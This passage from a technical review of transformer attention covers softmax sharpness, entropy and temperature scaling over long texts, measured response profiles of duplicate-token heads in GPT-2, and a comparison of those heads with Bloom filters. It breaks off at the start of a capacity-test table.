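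GPT-2 has no learned scale, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer β. They ran eight texts through the small and large versions of the model and took each head's highest score. The results ranged from 3 to 71, with almost all heads between 3 and 12. The layer averages started high, dipped, rose sharply in the middle layers and fell again. A high β would suit the repeat detectors in the first layer, but that layer's average doesn't show how sharp L0H1 or L0H5 is.

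The estimates are lower bounds if the score is βc. For example, a head whose best match in the eight texts had a cosine of 0.5 would have a β of twice its highest score. In real heads, the estimates can also be too high. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores does not affect the softmax output, but this method counts the constant as sharpness. The highest score may also belong to the attention sink rather than a matching word.

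Modern Hopfield networks give a second reading of attention as memory. Their stored patterns correspond to low points of an energy function, and the network recalls a pattern by moving downhill. As Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, set out, one attention step is one downhill step on the energy

E(ξ) = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β mᵢ · ξ) + ½ |ξ|² + constant

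where ξ is the query and the mᵢ are the stored patterns. The slope at ξ is ξ minus the softmax-weighted average of the patterns, so a step of size one takes the query exactly to that average. With a large β, each pattern has its own low point and the network returns a single memory. With a small β, the low points merge and it returns a blend. The correspondence is exact only if the keys also serve as the values, which isn't the case in GPT-2.

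Alswaidan and Varner estimate the value of β at which attention changes from blending memories to retrieving a single one. The cosines between a query and random patterns of d numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√d, and multiplying them by β gives scores with a standard deviation of β/√d. Attention begins to concentrate when this is about 1, at β ≈ √d. In a simulation with 16 patterns of 64 numbers, so that √d is 8, the change was centred between β = 5 and β = 10. Most of the GPT-2 estimates of β fall around the same values, which suggests that many of its heads are neither fully selective nor fully diffuse.

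The exponential greatly increases the number of items a head can keep apart. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ratio of noise from other stored items to signal from the right one, measured by squared length. For random keys and plain dot-product weights, the ratio is N/d, where N is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions in each key. With 1,000 items and 64 dimensions, the noise is about 16 times as strong as the signal. With exponential weights and the usual division by √d, it is less than a thousandth as strong. These results cover only random keys, and a near match such as "physician" adds far more noise than a random key does.

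### Measurements in larger models

Newer measurements find longer and less closely aligned vectors than in the idealised head. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, report that queries and keys often have lengths of 15 to 20 when each key has 128 numbers. The formula above then gives a β of about 20 to 35.

| Where the estimate comes from | β | ln 2 / β |
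|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, almost all heads, highest scores | 3 to 12 | 0.23 to 0.06 |
| GPT-2, sharpest head, highest score | 71 | 0.01 |
| Translation models, learned scale | 10 to 25 | 0.07 to 0.03 |
| Recent models, vector lengths | 20 to 35 | 0.03 to 0.02 |

The last row probably makes recent models look sharper than they are. Chen and colleagues also measured the cosines between queries and keys in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. Apart from the attention sink, the cosines stay in an interval around zero, and hardly any query points in the same direction as a key. So a matching query and key may have a cosine far below 1, the value for the idealised head.

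A key with a low cosine to the query can still be a strong match, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. In the Llama and Ministral models, the average query and the average key point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine between −0.58 and −0.73 in the layers tested. This offset lowers all scores together. If unrelated tokens have a cosine of −0.3, a token at 0.2 stands out as much as one at 0.5 would among tokens at 0.

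The profile therefore depends on the product of β and the difference in cosine between an exact repeat and an unrelated token. The exponent that Chen and colleagues give for most practical settings implies that the cosines span an interval of about 0.6. If a head used this whole interval to separate repeats from unrelated tokens, its profile would match that of an idealised head with β between 12 and 21. This estimate is rough because the interval leaves out the highest 0.1% of cosines, on average eight keys per query in a text of 8,000 tokens, and the exact repeats could be among them.

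Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of computer code and measured each head's spread, the gap between its highest and lowest scores, which offsets don't affect. In the 2B model, the spread averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. In the 7B model, it averaged 5.8 and ranged from 0.1 to 32.7. Cosines can differ by at most 2, so β must be at least half the spread. For the average head, that minimum is about 3, which is too low to show whether the profile is wide or narrow. The range between heads is more informative, since a head with a spread of 0.1 gives all tokens almost the same score, however similar they are.

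### Width and entropy

Researchers often describe how focused a head is by its attention entropy:

H = −Σ w ln w

where the sum runs over the attention weights w. The number e^H is roughly how many tokens share the attention. It is 1 if a single token gets everything, and 10 if ten tokens get equal shares. The formula contains no similarities, so entropy alone can't reveal whether the tokens that share the attention are exact repeats, near matches or neither.

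A sharp head can have high entropy. If β is 25 and the text contains ten earlier occurrences of "doctor" among 500 unrelated words, each occurrence gets a tenth of the attention, so e^H is 10 even though the head attends only to exact repeats. The head with β = 12 and Z = 10 from the table has a very wide profile, but in a text with "physician" and no "doctor", it puts 98% of its attention on "physician". If ten unrelated tokens share the rest, e^H is only 1.2.

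Within a single text, increasing β never raises the entropy, but it can make the profile either narrower or wider. Alswaidan and Varner derive that the entropy changes with β at a rate of −β times the attention-weighted variance of the similarities, and a variance can't be negative. If an exact repeat is present, the width is ln 2 / β, so it shrinks as β increases. For a near match on its own, the width can grow. Among 1,000 unrelated tokens that score 0, the width is 0.43 at β = 12 but 0.72 at β = 25, where a token with a similarity of just 0.28 gets half of the attention. Comparing different heads or texts is harder still, because the number of matches and the competition from other tokens can also differ.

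*ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) ranked tokens by the attention each head in Llama 3.1-8B gave them while the model looked for one fact in 8,000 tokens of filler. Outside the first layer, the heads largely agreed on which tokens ranked highest. Their main difference was in entropy, which varied widely because some heads spread their attention over many more tokens than others. The researchers used the agreement between heads to speed up the model, ranking blocks of text with one averaged head instead of 32 and giving each head its own quota of blocks. Accuracy on a set of long-text tasks was 90.2%, compared with 89.5% for full attention.

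If two heads rank tokens identically, a difference in β is enough to make one of them more diffuse. But the heads may not be ranking tokens by similarity. Their rankings could also agree because of attention sinks and other tokens that attract most heads, so the result doesn't show that the diffuse heads have wider response profiles.

### Why attention spreads out in longer texts

Entropy also tends to rise as a text gets longer, even if the head's sharpness stays the same. Veličković and colleagues prove that this must eventually happen in any softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and n the number of tokens. The total that softmax divides by is at least n times the exponential of the lowest score. No token can therefore get a weight above e^δ / n, and by the same argument none can get a weight below e^(−δ)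 / n. If δ stays fixed while n grows, all weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, including the weight of a perfect match.

The scores in a language model do have fixed limits, according to a second theorem in the same work. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each later layer either applies a continuous function, which keeps a bounded region bounded, or takes weighted averages, which stay within the same bounds. The queries and keys, and therefore the scores, are bounded however long the text is. The theorem assumes that the head can attend to the whole text and that nothing sharpens the softmax as the text grows.

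How soon this matters depends on β. In the idealised head, an exact repeat among n unrelated tokens gets a weight of e^β / (e^β + n), which falls to one half when n equals e^β.

| β | Unrelated tokens that halve the weight of an exact repeat |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 6 | 403 |
| 12 | about 163,000 |
| 25 | about 72 billion |

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. That length would hardly affect a head with a β of 12, while a head with a β of 3 would fail to pick out an exact repeat even in a short paragraph. The spreads measured in Gemma also limit how much attention one token can get. With a spread of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention. A head needs a spread of at least 8.3 to give one of those tokens half of its attention, and the average head in these models has a smaller spread.

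Veličković and colleagues also observed the effect in a small model with one attention head. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items to report the category of the item with the highest value. The model was right for 98.6% of sets of 16, 53.8% of sets of 1,024 and 12.4% of sets of 16,384. The range of values was the same throughout, but the attention on the top item fell as the sets grew. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies the same dilution as the reason a language model fails to find the right document when its prompt contains a very large collection.

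As a text gets longer, unrelated tokens take attention weight from both near matches and exact repeats, so a head that detects repeats may miss an exact repeat that it would find in a shorter text. This dilution doesn't change the ratio of a near match's weight to an exact repeat's, which stays at exp(−β(1 − c)).

### Lowering the temperature as texts grow

One remedy is to sharpen the softmax as the number of tokens, n, rises. Papers usually describe this as lowering the temperature, which divides all scores, so a lower temperature means a larger β. Scalable-Softmax (2025), as summarised in *TabICLv2* (2026), multiplies the scores by s · ln n, where each head learns its own s.

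In the idealised head, this amounts to setting β = s · ln n. A token with similarity c then has the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sc))

among n unrelated tokens. The midpoint is at c = 1/s for every length. With s = 2, a token with a similarity of 0.5 gets half of the attention whether it competes with a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. The curve around this midpoint becomes steeper, however. A token with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.20 of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 0.09 among 100,000, while one at 0.6 rises from 0.80 to 0.91. If s is below 1, even an exact repeat loses its weight as the text grows.

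Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested the logarithmic rule in a setting with no other source of error. In the card game SET, certain triples of cards form a set. The task was to tell whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a given card in hand. An attention layer with weights fixed by hand scored every pair on the table, and a correct pair always scored 1.5 points higher than the nearest wrong one. The layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards when the temperature was tuned for 8, and at 256 cards when it was tuned for 32. When the temperature fell as the logarithm of the number of pairs grew, the layer was right on every deal tested, up to 364 cards. Over that range, the sharpness had to rise from 2.7 to 7.9.

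The logarithmic rule assumes that the competitors stay at a fixed distance below the winner. Real texts also contain near matches, and these can matter more than length. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, let N(t) be the number of tokens that score within t of the highest score, including the top token itself. They prove that the sharpness at which attention changes from diffuse to concentrated grows in step with the largest value of

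ln N(t) / t

over all gaps t. Far below this value the leading tokens get almost equal weights, and far above it the top token takes everything.

Suppose an exact repeat competes with 1,000 unrelated tokens at c = 0. The only gap is 1, so the formula gives β = ln(1,001), or 6.9. If we add nine near matches at c = 0.9, ten tokens are within 0.1 of the top, and the formula gives β = ln(10) / 0.1, or 23. At β = 6.9, the repeat would now get 15% of the attention, and the near matches would get most of the rest. At β = 23, the repeat gets 53%. The nine near matches therefore require more than three times the sharpness that the 1,000 unrelated tokens do.

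Earlier theories and methods had called for β to grow with ln n, its square root, or its square. Hayase and Karakida attribute these differences to different assumptions about how the scores are arranged. To test this, they looked for the best power of ln n in two models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, an Alibaba model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, predictions were best with a power of 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. Counting competitors in the model's attention scores gave estimates of about 2.3 and 1.75. In a model of GPT-2's size, trained from scratch with a separate learned β for every position, the learned values followed a power of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with estimates of 0.52 to 0.69 from the scores. The agreement is rough, but the estimates were on the correct side of 1 in all eight comparisons. The theory takes the scores as given, so it can't predict the right power before a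 model has been trained and measured.

Other methods adjust the temperature to what the head is doing. *SharpDraft* (2026) speeds up text generation by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. It scales the small model's queries with the number of keys, aiming to keep the top tokens' share of attention near a reference level. Veličković and colleagues lower the temperature when a head's entropy is high and never raise it. Without retraining, this raised their small model's score from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty classic algorithms, and the version with the adjustment did better than the one without it on nearly all of them.

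The gains on the largest sets are small because a lower temperature only gives more weight to whichever token scores highest, and in a large set that may be the wrong one. Mohsenvand trained 20 networks on the same highest-value task and found that each had learned slightly different scores for different categories of item. These errors equaled only 2 to 6 thousandths of the range of values, so they did no harm in sets of 16, but many values in a set of 4,096 are closer together than that. Even at zero temperature, where the top-scoring item gets all the attention, the networks were right on only 36.3% of these larger sets. Likewise, if a near match scores above the exact repeat in a head that detects repeats, lowering the temperature shifts attention from the exact repeat to the near match.

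## Response profiles measured in GPT-2

In February 2026 Balogh published response profiles for four heads in GPT-2 small: L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0. L0H5 responds almost only to exact repeats, while L1H11 still responds to some words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the current word's. Nobody else seems to have published similar measurements across levels of similarity, for GPT-2 or for a larger model, so the profiles depend on one author's choice of sentences and how he scored them.

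### Finding the heads

Balogh ran the model on his 100 sentence triplets (repeat, no repeat, synonym) and measured all 144 heads. He took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings, and kept only pairs that lie close together in it. For each head he calculated four numbers:

- Hit attention is the average weight that a repeated token gives to its first occurrence.
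- Selectivity is hit attention divided by a baseline, the average weight that an unrepeated token gives to a random earlier position.
- The miss rate is the share of repeats that give their first occurrence less than 0.01.
- The synonym ratio is the average weight that a synonym gives to the original word, divided by hit attention.

A head qualified if its selectivity was above 3, its miss rate below 10% and its hit attention above 0.05. Four heads did.

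| Head | Hit attention | Baseline | Selectivity | Misses | Synonym ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 | 0% | 0.08 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 | 0% | 0.01 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 | 0% | 0.29 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 | 0.4% | 0.25 |

A somewhat different threshold would have picked the same four heads, because the next head's selectivity was only 2.7. A copy of the network with random weights had no such heads, so they arise in training. The selectivities are imprecise because calculating them involves dividing by very small baselines. For L0H1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 105 to 201.

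Multiplying the synonym ratio by the selectivity compares the attention from a synonym to the original word with the baseline attention from an ordinary word. Attention from a synonym is about 15 times the baseline in L1H11 and about 12 times in L0H1. In L0H5, it is no higher than the baseline, so this head responds to "physician" after "doctor" as it would to any other new word.

### Overlap with known duplicate-token heads

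Balogh acknowledges that the first three heads in the table were already known as duplicate-token heads. When he ranked all 144 heads by a duplicate-token score, L0H5 came first, L0H1 second and L1H11 fourth.

Other work supports this for L0H1 and L0H5. Wang and colleagues had identified L0H1 as a duplicate-token head. The blog post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* splits each first-layer attention weight into one factor for the earlier token's position and another for its content. By this analysis, L0H1 and L0H5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. L0H5 attends to copies about equally at all distances, while L0H1 attends only to nearby ones.

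The evidence on L1H11 and L3H0 conflicts. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 128 strings of 100 random tokens, with each string repeated once. Each repeated token therefore came exactly 100 positions after the original, compared with six in the sentence about the doctor.

| Head | Attention to the first copy, Balogh's sentences | Attention to the first copy, 100 positions back | Attention to the current token itself |
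|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.703 | 0.639 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.660 | 0.163 |
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.918 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.030 | 0.900 |

(The last column averages over both halves of the random strings, so it can't be added to the one before.)

Distance probably explains the low figures for L0H1 and L1H11, although the two tests also use different words. It doesn't explain why L3H0 came only 50th in Balogh's ranking. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank L3H0 second, Wang and colleagues count it among their duplicate-token heads, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) identifies it as the head that shows the behaviour most strongly. The low rank is also odd given Balogh's own finding that L3H0 gives repeated tokens 0.277 of its attention. He later removed L3H0 from his list because of its behaviour in a test with many unrelated words.

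Balogh claims that his heads are more general than other duplicate-token heads, which Wang and colleagues had found in sentences about people. He measured attention to repeated nouns, verbs, adjectives and random tokens, and compared his heads with those in the top 15 by duplicate-token score that had not met his criteria. On average, his heads gave 0.276 of their attention to repeated words other than names, and the comparison heads gave 0.099. On an index of how well the response carries over from names to other words, his heads scored 0.70 and the comparison heads scored 0.49.

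Part of this gap comes from how the groups were chosen. Balogh selected heads that attended strongly to repeated content words and compared them with heads that did not meet that criterion. The response to words other than names was also not new, since Wang and colleagues had already tested their heads on random tokens.

### The current token as a competitor

The three repeat detectors attend mostly to the current token when nothing earlier matches it. A head that matches identical tokens should do this, because the current token is always identical to itself.

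In the second half of each random string, L0H5 gives 0.703 of its attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which leaves at most 0.297 for the current token itself. The current token averages 0.639 over the whole string, so it must average at least 0.98 in the first half, where there is no earlier copy.

Hit attention in the triplets is just under one half. This may be because, when "doctor" appears for the second time, both it and the first "doctor" match the query and share the attention almost equally.

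Because the head can also attend to the current token, every near match competes with a perfect one. If "physician" is the current word, an earlier "doctor" competes with "physician" itself, even though neither word has appeared twice. In the idealised head, the current token contributes e^β to Z, the total for the competing tokens. If the other tokens contribute little, the width becomes ln 3 / β, or about 1.1 / β. Such a head has a narrow profile in any context, unlike the head in the earlier example, whose width reached 0.81.

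### The similarity sweep

For the sweep, Balogh chose 100 target words that are single tokens in GPT-2: 50 nouns, 25 verbs and 25 adjectives, with roughly equal numbers of common, less common and rare words. For each target he looked for probe words at ten levels of cosine similarity between input embeddings, from 0.9 down to 0.0 in steps of 0.1. He put each pair into a fixed sentence frame, with the target first and the probe in place of its repeat. With "chapter" as the target, the exact repeat reads "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed". These words replaced the second "chapter":

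| Type of probe | Word |
|---|---|
| Cosine 0.9 | sections |
| Cosine 0.5 | trilogy |
| Cosine 0.1 | sulfur |
| WordNet synonym | section |
| Unrelated word of similar frequency | marble |

The ten levels give 1,000 sentences. The exact repeats and the unrelated words add 100 each, and the synonyms add 84, because WordNet had a suitable synonym for 84 of the targets. The total is 1,284 sentences.

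In each sentence, Balogh measured the attention weight from the probe to the target, which is five tokens earlier in the example. He counted any weight above 0.1 as a false match.

| Head | Attention at cosine 0.9, relative to an exact repeat | False matches at 0.9 | False matches at lower levels | False matches for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 17% | 37% | 0% at 0.5 | 0% |
| L0H1 | 44% | 58% | 0% at 0.4 | not given |
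| L3H0 | 53% | 59% | 0% at 0.4 | not given |
| L1H11 | 50% | 85% | 17% at 0.5, 1% at 0.4 | 15% |

For L1H11, the caption of Balogh's figure gives a rate of 17% at a cosine of 0.5, and his text gives 1% at 0.4. These figures are compatible because the rate falls by 68 points between 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 17 per 0.1, and by another 16 between 0.5 and 0.4.

L3H0 and L1H11 keep about the same share of their attention at 0.9, but L1H11 has many more false matches. The fixed threshold causes at least part of this difference. L3H0 gives less attention to an exact repeat, so half of that amount is closer to 0.1.

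L1H11's response to synonyms differs between the two tests. In the triplets, attention from synonyms to the original word averaged 0.14, above the threshold for a false match. In the sweep, only 15% of synonyms exceeded that threshold. Either a few synonyms with very strong attention to the original word raised the average in the triplets, or the synonyms in the two tests differ in how closely they match the original words.

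### What the similarity levels mean

The similarity levels are approximate because Balogh used the real English word nearest to each one. This matters most at 0.9, since many words may have no neighbour that close. If the best available word has a similarity of 0.8, its attention is recorded as the response to a 0.1 drop in similarity when the actual drop is 0.2, so the head looks sharper than it is.

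Unrelated tokens in GPT-2 typically have a cosine similarity above zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the embeddings in GPT-2's vocabulary have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector, so two tokens picked at random have an average cosine of at least 0.518², or 0.27. "Sulfur", at 0.1, is therefore less similar to "chapter" than a random token would be on average. True synonyms average 0.4 to 0.5 in Balogh's material, which is only moderately closer than random tokens, so a head that ignores words at 0.4 may be ignoring many synonyms.

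### How sharp the heads are

Balogh gives no values for the sharpness β, but his averages allow a rough estimate. In the idealised head, the odds of attending to an earlier token are

weight / (1 − weight) = e^(βc) / Z

If Z stays the same, lowering the similarity c by 0.1 divides these odds by e^(0.1β). The sweep gives attention only relative to an exact repeat, so we have to take the level of attention to an exact repeat from the triplets.

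For L0H5 that level is 0.452, which corresponds to odds of 0.82. At a cosine of 0.9, attention falls to 17% of this, or 0.077, and the odds fall by a factor of 9.9, to 0.083. Since ln 9.9 is 2.29, β is about 23.

| Head | Attention to an exact repeat | Attention at cosine 0.9 | β | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.077 | 23 | 0.05 |
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.210 | 12 | 0.09 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.239 | 11 | 0.10 |

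Borrowing from the triplets has little effect on the estimates of β. If we assume instead that an exact repeat and the current token each get half of the attention, the estimates are 24, 13 and 11. The similarity levels could introduce a larger error. If the probes labelled 0.9 really averaged 0.8, all three estimates would be half as large.

These values are within or close to the range of 10 to 25 that Bricken and Pehlevan found in translation models. The comparison is loose because their values multiply the cosine of a query and a key, while the estimates here use the cosine of two input embeddings.

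By this measure, L0H5 is about twice as sharp as the other two heads, while L0H1 and L1H11 are nearly the same. Balogh calls L0H1 "precise" and L1H11 "broad", but the two differ mainly at lower similarities.

Distance also affects which tokens L0H1 attends to. It gives about 0.21 of its attention to a word five tokens back with a similarity of 0.9. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' random strings, it gave only 0.133 to an identical token 100 positions back. In a long text, a recent near match could therefore get more attention from this head than a distant exact repeat.

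### Where a single β fails

For L1H11, which has a β of 11, the formula gives a word at a cosine of 0.5 only 0.004 of the attention. This is far below the threshold of 0.1, so there should be no false matches, but the measured rate is 17%. The head would need a β of about 4 for such a word to reach the threshold.

The formula also fails at 0.9 for all three heads. If β and Z were the same for every word, all probes at a given level would get the same attention, and the false-match rate would be either 0% or 100%. At 0.9, it would be 0% for L0H5 and 100% for L0H1 and L1H11. The measured rates are 37%, 58% and 85%, so words at the same level get very different amounts of attention.

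An average over such different words can hide the profile of each one. If half of the words at a similarity of 0.9 got as much attention as an exact repeat and the other half got none, the average would be 50%, the value measured for L1H11. No single word would get 50%, and the β of 11 would describe neither group.

There are several reasons to expect differences between words:

- The head's own comparison may rank pairs differently from the cosine of their embeddings. With β at 11, a pair reaches the threshold if the head treats its similarity as 0.8 or more. One in six of the pairs at 0.5 would have to be this close for L1H11.
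- L1H11 reads vectors that the first layer has already changed, which may have brought two words closer together or moved them apart.
- Embeddings differ in length. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that rare tokens in GPT-2 tend to have longer embeddings, the opposite of the pattern in the older LSTM models. Position then counts for less, which could make a first-layer head sharper for rare words than for common ones.

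Balogh varied the frequency and part of speech of his targets, but he reports the results for all of them together. He has released the sentences and the raw attention data, so anyone could plot a separate curve for each target and see how much the curves differ.

### Why the curves are S-shaped

Balogh describes the curves as sigmoidal, or S-shaped, and takes this as a sign of locality-sensitive hashing. This technique gives each item a short code so that a computer can find likely matches by comparing codes. The more similar two items are, the more likely they are to share a code, and combining several codes can make this relationship S-shaped.

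Softmax produces an S-shaped curve without any codes, as the formula for a near match on its own shows. Any head whose score rises steadily with similarity will therefore show at least part of an S. These heads should show mostly the lower part, because an exact repeat, the most similar a word can be, gets just under half of the attention, which is near the midpoint of the curve.

The false-match rate can form a complete S-shaped curve for a different reason. Words at the same similarity level get different amounts of attention. Nearly all of them get more than 0.1 at high similarity and almost none do at low similarity, with the share changing gradually in between. Almost any score that varies from word to word would produce this curve.

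The curves are compatible with hashing, but they don't favour it over an ordinary dot product followed by softmax. Evidence for hashing would have to show something like codes in the head, such as the same response to all words within a group and a sharply different response to words outside it. Balogh says that confirming the idea would require analysing the weights directly.

### Repeats in natural text

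Balogh ran the heads on 761 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to find out whether they behave the same way outside his templates. Each passage had up to 256 tokens, and together they contained 35,998 pairs of a token's first and second occurrences.

| Head | Selectivity in the triplets | Selectivity in WikiText-103 | Misses in WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 74 | 53.8 | 0.0% |
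| L0H1 | 146 | 49.3 | 0.0% |
| L1H11 | 53 | 22.6 | 0.0% |
| L3H0 | 51 | 15.4 | 0.8% |

Other heads from the same layers had an average selectivity of 0.6, so all four clearly respond to repeats in natural text. Balogh attributes the lower values to words such as "the" and "of", which repeat very often. Distance may also matter. L0H5, which finds repeats at any distance, lost the least selectivity, and L0H1 lost two thirds. But L3H0 lost even more, although it attends strongly to tokens 100 positions back.

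The miss rate is surprisingly low. It rounds to 0.0%, so at most 17 of the 35,998 pairs were misses. L1H11 gave only 0.030 of its attention to tokens 100 positions back in the random strings, and according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, L0H1 detects only nearby copies. One would expect some of the more distant pairs in a 256-token passage to get less than 0.01 attention. Balogh doesn't break the results down by distance, so the reason is unclear.

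This check covers only exact repeats. The response to near matches in natural text, where the competing words and distances vary, has not yet been measured.

### Other models

Balogh applied the same selection criteria to two larger versions of GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small. The parameter counts below exclude embeddings, so GPT-2 small is listed at 85 million instead of 124 million.

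| Model | Parameters | Heads | Heads that qualify | In early / middle / late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 million | 144 | 3 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 302 million | 384 | 3 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 720 | 27 | 22 / 5 / 0 |
| Pythia-160M | – | 144 | 4 | 3 / 1 / 0 |

Most of these heads are in early layers, and none are in late ones. The totals are harder to compare, because the count for GPT-2 small leaves out L3H0, which met the criteria but failed the later test with unrelated words. The other counts show no such exclusion, so they may include heads that would fail the same test. GPT-2 large has nine times as many qualifying heads as GPT-2 medium but less than twice as many heads in total. Four models are too few to show whether this is part of a trend.

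Balogh gives synonym ratios of 0.2 to 0.6 for every model, but L0H1 and L0H5 fall below that range, with ratios of 0.08 and 0.01. He ran the similarity sweep only on GPT-2 small, so the widths of the heads in the other three models are unknown.

*HeadMem* (2026) measured how heads in several larger models respond to exact matches. In each model, it tested 16 heads that retrieve information from earlier text, using repeated random tokens. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads as a group attended to the token after the match, as induction heads do. In Qwen2.5, they attended to the matching token itself, like the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2. Like the other tests on random tokens, this one provides little information about near matches.

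*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in a 7-billion-parameter model reading ordinary prose. Nearly all heads that responded strongly to a single matching token responded more strongly when the token before it also matched, with an increase of about tenfold in some heads. For these heads, a repeated word in a new context is only a partial match, so a profile based on single words would miss part of what they compare. In GPT-2, this could apply to L1H11 but not to L0H1 or L0H5, because a head in the first layer has no information about a token's neighbours.

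## Do repeat-detecting heads work like Bloom filters?

A Bloom filter is a data structure that tests whether an item is in a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, and repeat-detecting heads make the same kind of mistake. Balogh argues that L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 are Bloom filters whose set is the earlier tokens of a text. The comparison goes beyond the response profiles by predicting what should happen to false matches as a text fills with different words.

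### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at the start, and k hash functions. Each hash function assigns every possible item to one of the m positions. The assignment looks random but is always the same for a given item. To add an item to the set, the filter sets the item's k bits to 1. To check an item, it looks up the same k bits. If any are 0, the item can't be in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits.

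Suppose a filter has ten bits and two hash functions, and we add "doctor" and "patient".

| Word | Positions | In the set? | Bits found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 2 and 7 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| patient | 4 and 7 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| medicine | 3 and 7 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| marble | 2 and 4 | no | 1, 1 | yes (false positive) |

"Marble" gets a false positive because "doctor" set bit 2 and "patient" set bit 4, regardless of what "marble" means. Ordinary hash functions assign even near-identical items to unrelated bits, so "doctors" would be no more likely than "marble" to cause an error.

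The error rate follows from how full the row is. Adding n items sets a bit kn times, and each time a given bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/m. It is therefore still 0 at the end with a probability of about e^(−kn/m). A new item passes if all k of its bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

In the example, the false-positive rate is 11% after two items, 40% after five and 96% after twenty. The filter can always accept another item, but eventually nearly all its bits are 1 and it returns yes for almost everything. Keeping the rate near 1% takes about ten bits per item.

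### Filters that accept similar items

A variant of the Bloom filter checks whether the set contains something close to x, not necessarily x itself. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher, in *Distance-Sensitive Bloom Filters*, replaced the ordinary hash functions with ones that tend to give similar items the same position. Their main example uses strings of 0s and 1s and measures distance as the share of places in which two strings differ. Each hash function reads ℓ places chosen at random, so two strings at distance z get the same position with probability (1 − z)^ℓ.

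Suppose the filter holds 1,000 strings and has to separate strings that differ from a stored one in at most 10% of positions from strings that differ from every stored one in at least 40%. Each hash function in the design then reads 21 positions. When the filter checks a close string, each bit it looks up is set with a probability of at least 0.9²¹, or about 11%. For a distant string, the probability is at most 1,000 × 0.6²¹, or about 2%.

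Even a close string fails most of the checks, so the filter can't require all k bits to be 1. Instead, it counts how many are 1 and returns yes if the count reaches a threshold. With 32 hash functions and a threshold of two, the filter could miss up to 12% of the strings at a distance of 10%, because their counts fall short by chance. It never misses an exact copy, because all k bits are 1.

*Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives* (Goswami, Pagh and colleagues, 2016) studies filters that must not miss close items either. The filter must return yes for anything within distance r of a stored item, and it should nearly always return no for anything farther than c · r from every stored item, where c is at least 1. Between those distances, it may return either answer.

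### Balogh's argument

Applied to GPT-2, the argument has four premises:

- The heads almost never miss a token that has occurred before.
- They sometimes respond to a token that hasn't occurred.
- These false matches become more common as the text fills with distinct tokens.
- Later layers use the result as a yes-or-no answer to whether the token has occurred.

Balogh describes his evidence as behavioural. It concerns how the heads respond, and he leaves open whether their weights implement anything like a filter.

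He found hardly any misses in either the sentence triplets or the Wikipedia passages, but he counted a miss only when a repeat got less than 0.01 of the attention, and a false match only when a different token got more than 0.1. A Bloom filter applies the same rule to every item. In the random strings that Yamagiwa and colleagues used, L1H11 gave an average of 0.030 of its attention to a copy 100 tokens back, so at most 30% of the copies can have received more than 0.1. With a single cut-off of 0.1, the head would therefore miss at least 70% of repeats at that distance. No softmax head can guarantee a hit in a text of unlimited length, because attention spreads out as tokens accumulate.

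False matches occur, and the similarity sweep shows that they depend on similarity. This rules out a classical Bloom filter, whose errors are random, so Balogh turns to the distance-sensitive kind. But almost any gradually falling curve satisfies Goswami and colleagues' definition for some choice of r and c, because the definition allows any response between the two radii. The prediction about filling up is a better test, because a plain similarity comparison has no bits to fill.

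### The capacity test

Balogh used 200-token inputs, each made up of a prefix of 5 to 180 distinct tokens, five new tokens as probes, and padding. A probe counted as a false match if its attention exceeded 0.1. The table shows the share of probes that were false matches. L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 are control heads.

| Head | 5 distinct tokens | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
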